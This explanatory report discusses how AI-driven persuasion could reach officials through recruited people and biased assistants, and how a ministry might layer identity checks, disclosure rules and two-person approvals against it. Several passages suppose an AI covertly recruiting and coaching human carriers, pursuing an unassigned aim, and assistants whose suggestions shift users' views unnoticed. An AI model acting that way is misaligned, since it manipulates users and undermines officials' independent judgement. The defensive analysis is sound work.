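Recruits are valuable because people treat a message differently when it comes from someone they know. The largest experiment on this is *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012). On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed nearly all its adult American users a reminder to vote, with pictures of up to six friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. A random 1% saw the reminder without the pictures, and another 1% saw no reminder.

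Bond and colleagues matched about 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who had seen their friends' faces than among those who had seen only the reminder. The reminder alone had no measurable effect. Seeing the faces also affected people's close friends. The researchers estimated that the message produced 60,000 extra votes directly and 280,000 through friends. A repeat of the experiment during the 2012 presidential election again found an effect on both the people who saw the message and their close friends.

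In that experiment the message came from Facebook, with friends shown beside it. Later trials tested messages from people the recipients knew. Before the 2018 midterm elections, Outvote, an app that helps people text their friends about voting, randomised part of its system. *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout* (Schein, Vafa and colleagues, 2021) estimated that a friend's text raised turnout by about eight percentage points, though with a wide margin of error. Mass texts from strangers have usually raised it by less than one point. *Turnout Nation* (Green and McClellan, 2020) reports an increase of more than ten points in a small pilot where volunteers kept encouraging people they knew.

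All of these trials measured turnout. Getting a sympathetic friend to vote is easier than changing that friend's mind about a policy, and the volunteers chose whom to contact. The trials therefore support the claim that a friend's appeal is several times as effective as a stranger's, but they don't show how often a friend can change someone's mind.

### Writing with an AI

A person can also pass on an AI's influence without promoting anything. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and had been set to favour one side. People with an assistant wrote more in favour of its side, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had moved the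 same way.

GPT-3 is now a very old model, but newer work has found similar results. In the preprint *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) reported two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, on subjects such as the death penalty. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the position the AI's suggestions favoured, and most participants did not notice the bias. The suggestions shifted attitudes more than similar material presented as plain text. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

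That last result is more discouraging than those from experiments on conversations with AI, where a warning gave some protection. Perhaps people argue with a conversation partner but think of a sentence as their own once they have accepted it. This is only a guess, because the two kinds of experiment used different warnings and tasks.

The effect matters most where many people use the same assistant. Suppose the ministry invites comments on the two bids, and 1,000 people write who would have split evenly without the assistant's suggestions. If biased suggestions persuade 5% of one side's supporters to switch, the count becomes 525 to 475. Every letter still comes from a different person who means it, so personhood credentials would help the ministry count the opinions accurately, but the assistant would already have shifted some of them.

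### A simple model of spread

How far can a message travel once people start to pass it on? Let each recruit talk to k people, and let q be the share of those people who become recruits themselves. Each recruit then brings in m = k × q others on average. If s people start, they bring in s × m more, who bring in s × m², and so on. When m is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before, and the total including the starters is

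s + sm + sm² + … = s / (1 − m).

The values below are assumptions, with s set at 10.

| k | q | m | Recruits in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2% | 0.6 | 25 |
| 20 | 4% | 0.8 | 50 |
| 30 | 4% | 1.2 | Grows until it runs out of people |

In the first row, the ten starters bring in six people, those six bring in three or four more, and the chain soon dies out. The 25 recruits still hold 750 conversations. If 10% of the listeners change their minds, about 75 people are persuaded, most of whom never pass the message on.

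In the last row, each round is a fifth larger than the one before, so the thirtieth brings in almost 2,400 people. Doubling q turns a chain of 25 people into one with no natural limit. With capped messages to strangers, doubling the persuasion rate only doubles the number persuaded. A modest improvement in persuasion can matter much more when people pass the message on.

Chance also affects whether a chain dies out. With k at 30 and q at 4%, the chain from a single recruit dies out about two times in three, because that recruit may convince nobody. With ten starters, the chance that every chain dies out is only about 2%.

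The model overestimates the spread because it treats every listener as new. Friends have friends in common, so later recruits keep meeting people who have already heard the argument. The message also changes as people retell it. If m starts at 1.2 but each retelling cuts q by a quarter, the growth stops after one round and the total comes to about 46. An AI that talks to each new recruit directly could keep q at 4%, and the chain would then continue to grow.

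There is no good estimate of m for an AI's message. According to Lopez, the posting she studied peaked in June and July 2025. The decline that followed would fit a chain with m below 1, but changes to the model or a loss of novelty could also explain it.

### Why caps on strangers miss most of this

A rate limit on new contacts reduces s, the number of starters. If 2% of strangers become recruits, a persuader needs about 500 first contacts to find ten, and a defender can count those contacts. When m, the average number of people each recruit brings in, is below 1, the total falls in proportion to s, so halving the starters cuts the total in the table's first row from 25 to about 12. When m is above 1, the limit mainly delays the spread. For example, halving the starters when m is 1.2 delays it by about four rounds.

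The cap hardly affects k. Thirty conversations a month with friends, relatives and colleagues come to one a day, and none is a first contact. To cut k from 30 to 20, a service would have to limit how often people talk to those they already know. WhatsApp's limits on forwarding are a mild version of this. A stricter version would burden everyone who uses the service and still wouldn't limit conversations in person.

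Even the limit on s fails if people approach the persuader on their own initiative, as users of an AI assistant do. Only the company that runs the assistant can then notice that many users are being urged to write to the same official.

Coordination detection is more useful, although less so than against false accounts. Recruits have their own devices, addresses and habits, so they may have little in common except the person who recruited them. A platform could look for that connection, for example by checking whether twenty writers who don't know one another all received private messages from the same new account. A ministry can't see those messages, but it can ask its correspondents whether anyone suggested that they write.

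### Do people make reliable carriers?

Recruiting people to spread a message has serious drawbacks for a persuader, because people are slow, add their own opinions and sometimes refuse. In 2021 the agency Fazze offered to pay European bloggers to spread false claims about Western coronavirus vaccines, according to The Insider's *More than 180 websites spreading disinformation in Europe earned ad revenue* (2026). Léo Grasset in France and Mirko Drotschmann in Germany made the offers public instead, and the news media soon reported on Fazze's scheme.

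Recruits who are publicly known also have reputations to protect. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including influencers, political consultants and advertisers in India. The Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to praise a candidate rather than attack one, partly because they feared legal trouble and harm to their reputations. But Daepp and colleagues warn that these pressures do little to restrain outsiders who use AI to work across many countries and platforms.

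The risk of exposure grows with the number of recruits. If each of n recruits has an independent chance d of reporting the approach, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. With d at 5%, that is 64% for twenty recruits but only 5% for one. This gives some reason to expect that mass campaigns will be exposed, but very little reason to expect it in the case of the transport official, who may hear from just one inspector. Because d is close to zero for people who do not know they are working for a covert operator, Peace Data's twenty writers were less likely to expose it than the 64% figure suggests.

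A capable AI could also reduce several of these weaknesses. It could talk to thousands of people and ask for help only from those who already trusted it, which would lower d. It could help each recruit rehearse a conversation and review afterwards what went wrong. When a recruit began to have doubts, the AI might be the first to hear about them. No published experiment has tested such coaching over weeks or months, so its effect on q is unknown.

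Human-run campaigns offer limited evidence that recruiting real people is worth the effort. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that tracks such campaigns, found that Russian-aligned operations now use local influencers alongside AI-generated content, bot networks and proxy websites (GlobeNewswire's *The consequences are extremely serious* (2026)). These operators can already produce text cheaply and use false accounts, yet they still look for people their audience knows.

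Relying on thousands of recruits probably makes an AI campaign slower and easier to expose. Recruits are most dangerous when one respected person can reach one decision-maker.

### Rules about payment and interests

Some remedies depend on who is behind a speaker rather than on what the speaker argues. After two RT employees were indicted, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco called the US approach to foreign influence "actor-driven" (Justice Department's *Two RT Employees Indicted*). Prosecutors had to show where the money came from and who gave instructions, but they did not have to show that any video was false.

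**Disclosure of payment** is the simplest of these rules. Under US consumer law, people who promote a product are expected to disclose that its maker pays them. US rules for political posts are weaker, and in 2023 the Federal Election Commission decided not to require influencers to say on a post that a campaign had paid for it. The EU's political advertising law, which has applied since October 2025, requires paid political messages to name their sponsor and can cover an influencer's paid post.

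Disclosure is a weak safeguard when the speaker has false information. Tenet's commentators could honestly have named "Eduard Grigoriann" as their backer. A useful rule would therefore require anyone receiving a large payment to confirm the payer's identity through an independent source. Calling the bank named in the profile, on a number from the bank's own website, might have been enough to expose the false identity, just as calling a colleague back can expose someone imitating their voice.

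The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires anyone who does political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government, company or individual to register with the Justice Department. According to the indictment's summary of the law, the public register shows who the foreign client is, what work the agent does and how much the client pays. The agent must also put a conspicuous notice on material they distribute. The crime is wilfully avoiding registration, so the law has less force against someone whom the client has fooled. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the Act only for conduct that resembles traditional espionage. Britain opened its own register in July 2025.

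Neither register fits an AI well, because both are meant for people acting for a foreign state, company or person. If a foreign company directs the AI, the law may apply to the company's agents in the usual way. But if a domestic company runs the AI, or the AI pursues an aim that nobody gave it, there is no foreign client to name on the form.

**Conflict-of-interest rules** work inside an institution. The ministry can require everyone involved in the tender, including outside advisers, to declare income from either bidder, and can exclude anyone with such income from the decision. It can also publish a log of who contacted officials about the contract. The ministry can do all of this without judging whether an adviser's opinion is right.

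These rules are strongest against the paid voice, because money leaves records. They miss the sincere convert, who has no payment to declare. For unpaid correspondents, the ministry can put a few standard questions to anyone who writes about an open tender:

- Did anyone ask or encourage you to write?
- Has anyone paid you, or offered to?
- Have you met the people you are working with, and how can the ministry reach them?
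- Did an AI system suggest that you write, or supply any of your facts?

A paid liar will answer falsely, but the ministry can use the false statement later. Honest recruits are more helpful. A Peace Data writer could have named an editor whom nobody had ever met, and the people who emailed Hill volunteered that ChatGPT had sent them. The ministry should ask every correspondent the same questions, whichever bid they support, so that the questions don't become a way to discourage inconvenient letters.

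The retired inspector would probably answer yes to the last question. He still knows a great deal about signals, and his letter may be right, so the ministry has no reason to discard it. It can ask him which points came from the chatbot rather than from his own work on the line, and have an engineer check those against the bidders' documents. If the contract also needs approval from a second official who has not read the letter, the ministry will not award it on the inspector's sincerity alone.

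## Combining the checks and testing the result

The ministry can choose from four checks, and it knows that authentic channels and recruited people get past all of them. It has to decide where each check applies, what order to run them in, and what happens to a sender who fails one. It should decide this before the tender opens, because changing the rules in the last week would look like a favour to one bidder.

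### Five decisions

1. Name what the screening protects. Here it is the choice between two signalling contracts, so the list includes everyone who can change that choice: the official, the engineer who scores the bids, and the minister's adviser.
2. List every way to reach those people, including private phones, AI assistants, trade journals and colleagues.
3. Choose a default for senders whom the checks cannot verify: refuse the message, queue it or label it.
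4. Put the checks in order, usually with the cheapest first.
5. Decide who may grant exceptions.

Backup routes are easy to forget in the second step. The manual for Postfix, a mail server program, describes an old spammer trick of connecting to an organisation's backup mail server because its checks were weaker. Postfix can withhold approval from a machine that contacts only the backup. The ministry's equivalent may be a general enquiries address, or a secretary who forwards whatever looks important.

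| Default | Where it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The sender can easily use another route, and a notice explains which | Honest strangers may give up |
| Queue | Few messages arrive, and a delay does little harm | Anyone can fill the queue, and a queue nobody reads amounts to a refusal |
| Label | The audience is too large for staff to review each message | Labels barely weaken a good argument |

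Putting the checks in the right order can save a lot of money without changing which messages get through. Suppose two checks work independently, and check i costs cᵢ per message and stops a share rᵢ of messages. Running check 1 first costs c₁ + (1 − r₁)c₂ per message on average, and running check 2 first costs c₂ + (1 − r₂)c₁, so check 1 should go first if c₁/r₁ is smaller than c₂/r₂. If an authentication lookup costs a hundredth of a cent and stops half of all messages, while a phone call by a clerk costs $5 and stops 60%, then 1,000 messages cost about $2,500 with the lookup first and $5,000 with the call first. The values of c should also account for the honest sender's time and loss of privacy, which is a reason to ask for a personhood credential late.

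Postfix follows the same principle. Its first layer looks for hijacked computers, which send about 90% of spam according to its manual. This layer checks how a machine connects, without reading the message. One sign of a hijacked computer is that it starts sending before the server has sent its greeting. Layers that need more computing power, including those that read the text, handle only what remains.

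Exceptions need stricter rules than ordinary approvals because they switch the checks off. Each should cover one sender, one channel and one subject, and should expire. Postfix similarly puts machines that pass its tests on a list whose entries expire after a set time. The person who grants the exception should have no part in the tender and no previous contact with the sender. The form she uses should have space for who the sender is and how the ministry knows this, but not for the sender's argument, since she might otherwise grant the exception because the argument was persuasive. She also has to answer quickly, or busy colleagues will use their own phones instead.

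### A public platform and a ministry

| Decision | Public platform | Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| What to protect | The opinions of a large audience, and any count of them | One contract decision |
| Ways in | New, hijacked and recruited accounts; advertising | Email, phones, assistants, colleagues, outside experts |
| Default | Deliver under a low cap | Queue for a clerk |
| Order of checks | Authentication, caps, coordination detection, personhood | Authentication, past correspondence, a phone call, personhood |
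| Exceptions | An appeals team | An official outside the tender |

Suppose a platform has one million legitimate senders a day, and its checks wrongly fail 0.5% of them. If it refuses everyone who fails, it turns away 5,000 legitimate senders a day. If 10,000 fake accounts are also active each day and the checks stop 99% of them, the platform makes 14,900 refusals a day, and about a third are wrong. Reviewing them all by hand, at two minutes each, would take nearly 500 hours of work a day.

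A lower cap does less harm than a refusal. The platform could allow 20 new contacts a day to senders who pass and two to those who fail. The 9,900 fake accounts that fail could then reach at most 19,800 strangers a day instead of 198,000, while an honest person who failed could still write to friends and two strangers a day. Adler and colleagues similarly argue that personhood credentials are less likely to exclude people if a service requires them only for extra features.

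The ministry handles much less mail. If 40 strangers a week write to the people on its list, a check with a 0.5% error rate wrongly fails about one of them every five weeks. Even a 10% error rate puts only four honest letters a week in the queue, and a clerk can phone those senders. The clerk will read persuasive letters, so he should have no say in the contract.

### Two people and a second channel

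Companies face a similar problem with payments. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier and persuades an employee to send money to the wrong account. IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, puts the losses at $3 billion in 2025, and CyberScoop reports that most of this fraud used wire transfers. Finance departments commonly use two controls. One employee enters a payment and another releases it, and an employee calls the supplier on a number already on file before anyone changes the supplier's bank details.

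The phone call exposes an impostor, but it does nothing against a genuine supplier with a false story. The second employee may catch the false story, because she has not spent a week talking to the supplier. The loss figures can't show how well either control works, since they leave out the payments the controls stopped.

The ministry can require both controls for any decision above a set value. A phone call can confirm a supplier's bank account but not which signalling system is better, so the second official has to study the bids herself and write down her view before she hears her colleague's reasons.

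Suppose a persuader has a 10% chance of winning over each official. If the officials judge independently, the chance of winning over both is 1%. If the second official accepts whatever the first recommends four times out of five, that chance is at least 8%, and the second signature adds little protection. A shared source can also weaken the check, for example if both officials ask the same biased AI assistant.

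Against a perfect persuader (p = 1), a second signature adds nothing if the persuader can reach both people, so the ministry has to keep the second person out of reach. It could draw her name at random from ten qualified colleagues after the first official has signed, and have her decide the same day without outside contact. A persuader who had already won over one of the ten would have a 10% chance of having picked the right one. To be certain, the persuader would have to win over all ten, who might discuss it with each other.

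### Why layers do not multiply

Two checks that each stop 99% of attempts will together let through one attempt in 10,000 only if they fail independently. Identity checks all fail together against recruited people, because those people are real.

Suppose a persuader makes 1,000 attempts, 900 with fake accounts and 100 through recruited people, and the checks stop 99% of the first group and none of the second. Then 109 attempts get through, 9 from fake accounts and 100 (92%) from recruits. Adding a second layer of the same strength that also looks only for fake accounts would still let about 100 through. A manager who applied the checks' overall success rate of 89.1% to the remaining 109 might expect only about 12. A measure that stopped half of the recruits' attempts and no fake accounts would cut the 109 to 59.

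The persuader can also stop using fake accounts. If a recruited attempt costs c times as much as a fake one, the money for 900 fake attempts pays for 900/c recruited ones, and 100 + 900/c attempts get through.

| Cost of a recruited attempt, compared with a fake one (c) | Attempts that get through after the shift |
|---|---|
| The same | 1,000 |
| 10 times | 190 |
| 100 times | 109 |

If going through people costs 100 times as much as using a fake account, the persuader gains nothing by switching, because one fake account in 100 gets through anyway. If it costs ten times as much, switching pays, but the checks still cut the total from 1,000 to 190. Stopping 99.9% of fake accounts instead of 99% would leave the total at 190, so the ministry should then spend its money defending against the route through people.

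Recent age checks show such a shift, although among people looking for content rather than trying to persuade anyone. *Report on the use of age assurance*, by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, says that many pornography sites with age checks lost much of their traffic while some without them became more popular. Almost half of the pornography services that children visited had no checks. Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* reports that 33% of first-page results on Google and 54% on Bing led to pornography sites without age checks or other protections.

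Ofcom still considers the checks a success. In its monitoring study, half of the children who visited pornography sites reached only sites with checks, and 87% of visits lasted less than 30 seconds. Ofcom calls this deterrence, but adds that many of the children seem to have moved quickly from site to site.

Real people also help others get past age checks. Sims's *Kids are using fake mustaches, VPNs, and their parents' accounts* describes a British survey of 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents. About 32% of the children admitted getting round age checks, and about one parent in six had helped, mostly because they trusted the child and knew the service.

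### Tests a reviewer can run

The first test checks whether the text affects the decision. The reviewer takes 300 pairs of messages from the log, swaps the texts within each pair, keeps each sender's other data the same and runs the filter again. No decision should change. The swap has to come after the signature check, because putting a text in another sender's email would break the DKIM signature and change the result for a legitimate reason. If swapping changed the decision in 1% of pairs, the chance of seeing no change in 300 would be 5%. The test works best when each pair combines a very persuasive message with a very unpersuasive one. It can miss slow effects, such as a reputation score that rises with replies, so the reviewer should also examine where each input comes from.

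The second test measures the cost of one delivered contact. An authorised team uses its own test accounts to message recipients who have agreed to take part, and records how much it spends on each route and how many first contacts arrive. If $500 gets 20 messages delivered, each costs $25, and if 10% of recipients are persuaded, each persuaded person costs $250. The team should report the cost of the cheapest route rather than an average, because a persuader will choose the cheapest. A cost of $250 per person might make a mass campaign too expensive, but it would not protect the official.

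Such a test can also reveal that a check never runs. Biometric Update's *Accuracy minimums for age checks could bring Big Social in line* reports that KJR Labs opened 50 social media accounts in Australia after the country set a minimum age of 16. KJR Labs gave the user's age as 16 each time, and no platform asked for proof. Meta objected that, under the regulator's guidance, platforms move to formal verification when an account's behaviour suggests the user is a child or when somebody reports the account. A test that uses new accounts with little activity can't measure that later step, so the team should test both the sign-up check and the later step.

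Testers should retry after a failure, as a determined sender would. IBTimes UK's *Meta Removes 1.5 Million Under-16 Accounts* (2026) reports that Australia's eSafety Commissioner found platforms letting children repeat the same facial age check, sometimes more than ten times, until they passed. If a check wrongly passes 20% of children on each try, and the tries are independent, 89% will pass within ten tries.

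To test revocation, an issuer revokes a test credential and the reviewer presents it to each service every few minutes until the service refuses it. If a service updates its revocation list once a day, a revoked credential keeps working for 12 hours on average, long enough to contact about ten more strangers under a cap of 20 a day. Hourly updates would cut this to less than one. But faster updates can also exclude honest people. *ShadowPath* (2026), a paper on private revocation checks, warns that people with weak devices or with unreliable or expensive internet access may face more delays and refusals if services require up-to-date proof.

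Counting the legitimate senders that the filter refuses is harder, because many will never complain. Running the filter before launch in log-only mode, the default in Postfix, gives a first estimate. After launch, a person with no role in the tender can investigate a random sample of refused messages. If 30 out of 200 were legitimate, and the filter refused 2,000 messages that month, it wrongly refused about 300. The reviewer should also record who sent them, since an average can hide a group that the filter nearly always refuses.

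The ministry should also test its human safeguards. It can put a deliberate error in a practice contract file and see whether the second official finds it. If she approves every practice file, she is probably signing without checking.

### The cost to honest senders

The effect of a 0.5% error rate depends on how the errors are distributed. Someone who writes every day is refused about twice a year if errors are random, but if they come from a missing document, the same 5,000 people in every million are refused every day. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.3 billion people have no official digital identity for online transactions. They expect refugees in particular to have trouble getting or keeping a personhood credential, and warn that people must not lose theirs when they change citizenship or residence.

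York and Lalwani (2026), in *When No ID Means No Internet*, object to presenting age checks as a small loss of privacy in return for safer children, because this ignores the right to access information. Adler and colleagues see a risk in having no checks, too. If people can't tell AI systems from humans, they may distrust all strangers online, which could also hurt some groups more than others. A well-designed credential might even open services to people whom existing identity checks exclude.

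Honest people who fail a check need a different one, because unlimited retries help cheats and a ban on retries locks out people whom the software misreads. The ministry's clerk could accept a phone call, a visit, or a recommendation from a library or trade union.

For dissidents and whistleblowers, being identified can be worse than being refused access. Caragliano, in *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, describes how Facebook removed an Egyptian activist page with more than 400,000 followers on the day of the November 2010 parliamentary elections because its administrator used a pseudonym. The page was coordinating citizens who monitored the elections. Facebook restored it after someone in the United States agreed to act as administrator. Caragliano adds that hostile governments can exploit such rules by reporting activists who use false names.

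A personhood credential does not reveal its holder's name, but Adler and colleagues note that people may stay silent if they fear that it does. A worker at a bidding company who knows that its safety tests were faked therefore needs a way to tell the ministry without a credential. The ministry can let anyone write anonymously to an investigator, who checks the evidence and tells the official only what the documents confirm. A persuader can use this route too, but would have to persuade an investigator who doesn't award the contract.

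Checks also give power to whoever issues the credentials. *Clear Human Web* (2026), a paper on personhood tokens, points out that if the state issues the tokens, or the issuer shares its records with the state, the state knows who holds them. A token also shows who issued it, so one from a national issuer reveals the holder's country. Adler and colleagues add that a hostile government could silence critics by denying them credentials. They recommend independent audits, minimal data collection and a choice of issuers, even though having several issuers lets one person hold several credentials.

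Finally, a "verified" badge may make a message more persuasive than it deserves to be. Adler and colleagues expect verified speakers to gain credibility and unverified ones to lose it. Suppose the retired inspector's letter, based on a biased chatbot's advice, has a 10% chance of changing the official's mind, and a badge raises this to 15%. The letter would have reached her even without the check, so the check has increased her risk from this route by half. A plainer notice, such as "one person, checked by the post office in March; nobody has checked the claims", would probably do less harm than the badge.

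### Real-name rules and their defenders

South Korea tried compulsory identity checks nationwide. Caragliano recounts that a 2004 election law required people to enter their national registration number before they posted on election sites. In 2007 the government extended the rule to all sites with more than 300,000 visitors a day, and two years later it lowered the threshold to 100,000. Users could keep their screen names, but sites had to identify them. Rather than comply, Google switched off uploads and comments on its Korean YouTube site, and users avoided the restriction by choosing another country in their settings.

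The rule had little clear effect on abuse. Poynter (2012) cites a study by the Korean regulator in which malicious comments fell by only 0.9%. Other researchers compared comments on two sites from 2005 to 2010 and found a significant improvement overall but no significant change in how particular users behaved, perhaps because some abusive users stopped posting. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (2015) analysed comments on Korean political news and found that the compulsory rule increased inflammatory comments, while a voluntary approach significantly reduced them.

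The rule also created large stores of personal data. Hackers stole the details of 35 million users of the social network Cyworld. In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down. According to CYRILLA's *Identity Verification System on Internet*, the court accepted the aim of preventing illegal acts but held that less restrictive means existed. Lee (2012) reports in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* that the judges believed the rule discouraged people from voicing dissent for fear of punishment.

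The same court later allowed identity checks on message boards run by public bodies, a ruling that matters more for a ministry. According to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*, the majority said that people use these boards to discuss matters of public interest and almost anyone can take part, so users should accept more responsibility. It added that deleting posts or punishing people afterwards would protect the boards less effectively. The four dissenting judges replied that anonymous speech needs the most protection when it concerns public affairs. They were two votes short of the six needed to strike down a law.

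Other evidence supports verification. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compared two Chinese investment platforms that introduced real-name checks at different times and found that information quality improved on the one that adopted them first. Such checks may benefit a forum for investment tips more than one where people criticise the government.

The age-check industry argues that critics are judging bad checks. The Age Verification Providers Association says KJR's results show that age assurance "has barely been tried". Biometric Update's *UK, Australia evidence points to weak age checks, not VPNs* cites a British government survey of children. Of those who had been asked for government ID, 86% thought the check was effective, while 54% of those who had been given a tick-box check thought it was ineffective. The survey measured only children's opinions of whether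 the checks work, but it does suggest that the type of check matters.

Privacy groups and the industry also disagree about the risks of age checks. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) counts them among the new barriers governments are putting up online, and argues that current technology cannot remove their privacy and security risks. Biometric Update's *Age assurance reshapes the internet as platform accountability gains ground* replies that this argument treats very different methods as equally risky and ignores providers that already work to international standards. US law has moved in favor of age checks. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law on age checks for sexual material because it placed only an incidental burden on adults' speech, according to Wikimedia Foundation's *Online age verification explained (Part 3/3)* (2026).

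Adler and colleagues have the best answer to the Korean experience. A service that accepts personhood credentials doesn't need to collect the names and ID numbers that Korean websites had to, so it can't leak them. They also warn that without such a tool, institutions overwhelmed by AI accounts may demand full legal identities instead. The Korean studies measured rudeness, so they provide little evidence on whether identity checks stop one actor from posing as many. But they do give the platform a reason to make verification voluntary and to reward it with a higher cap on new contacts.
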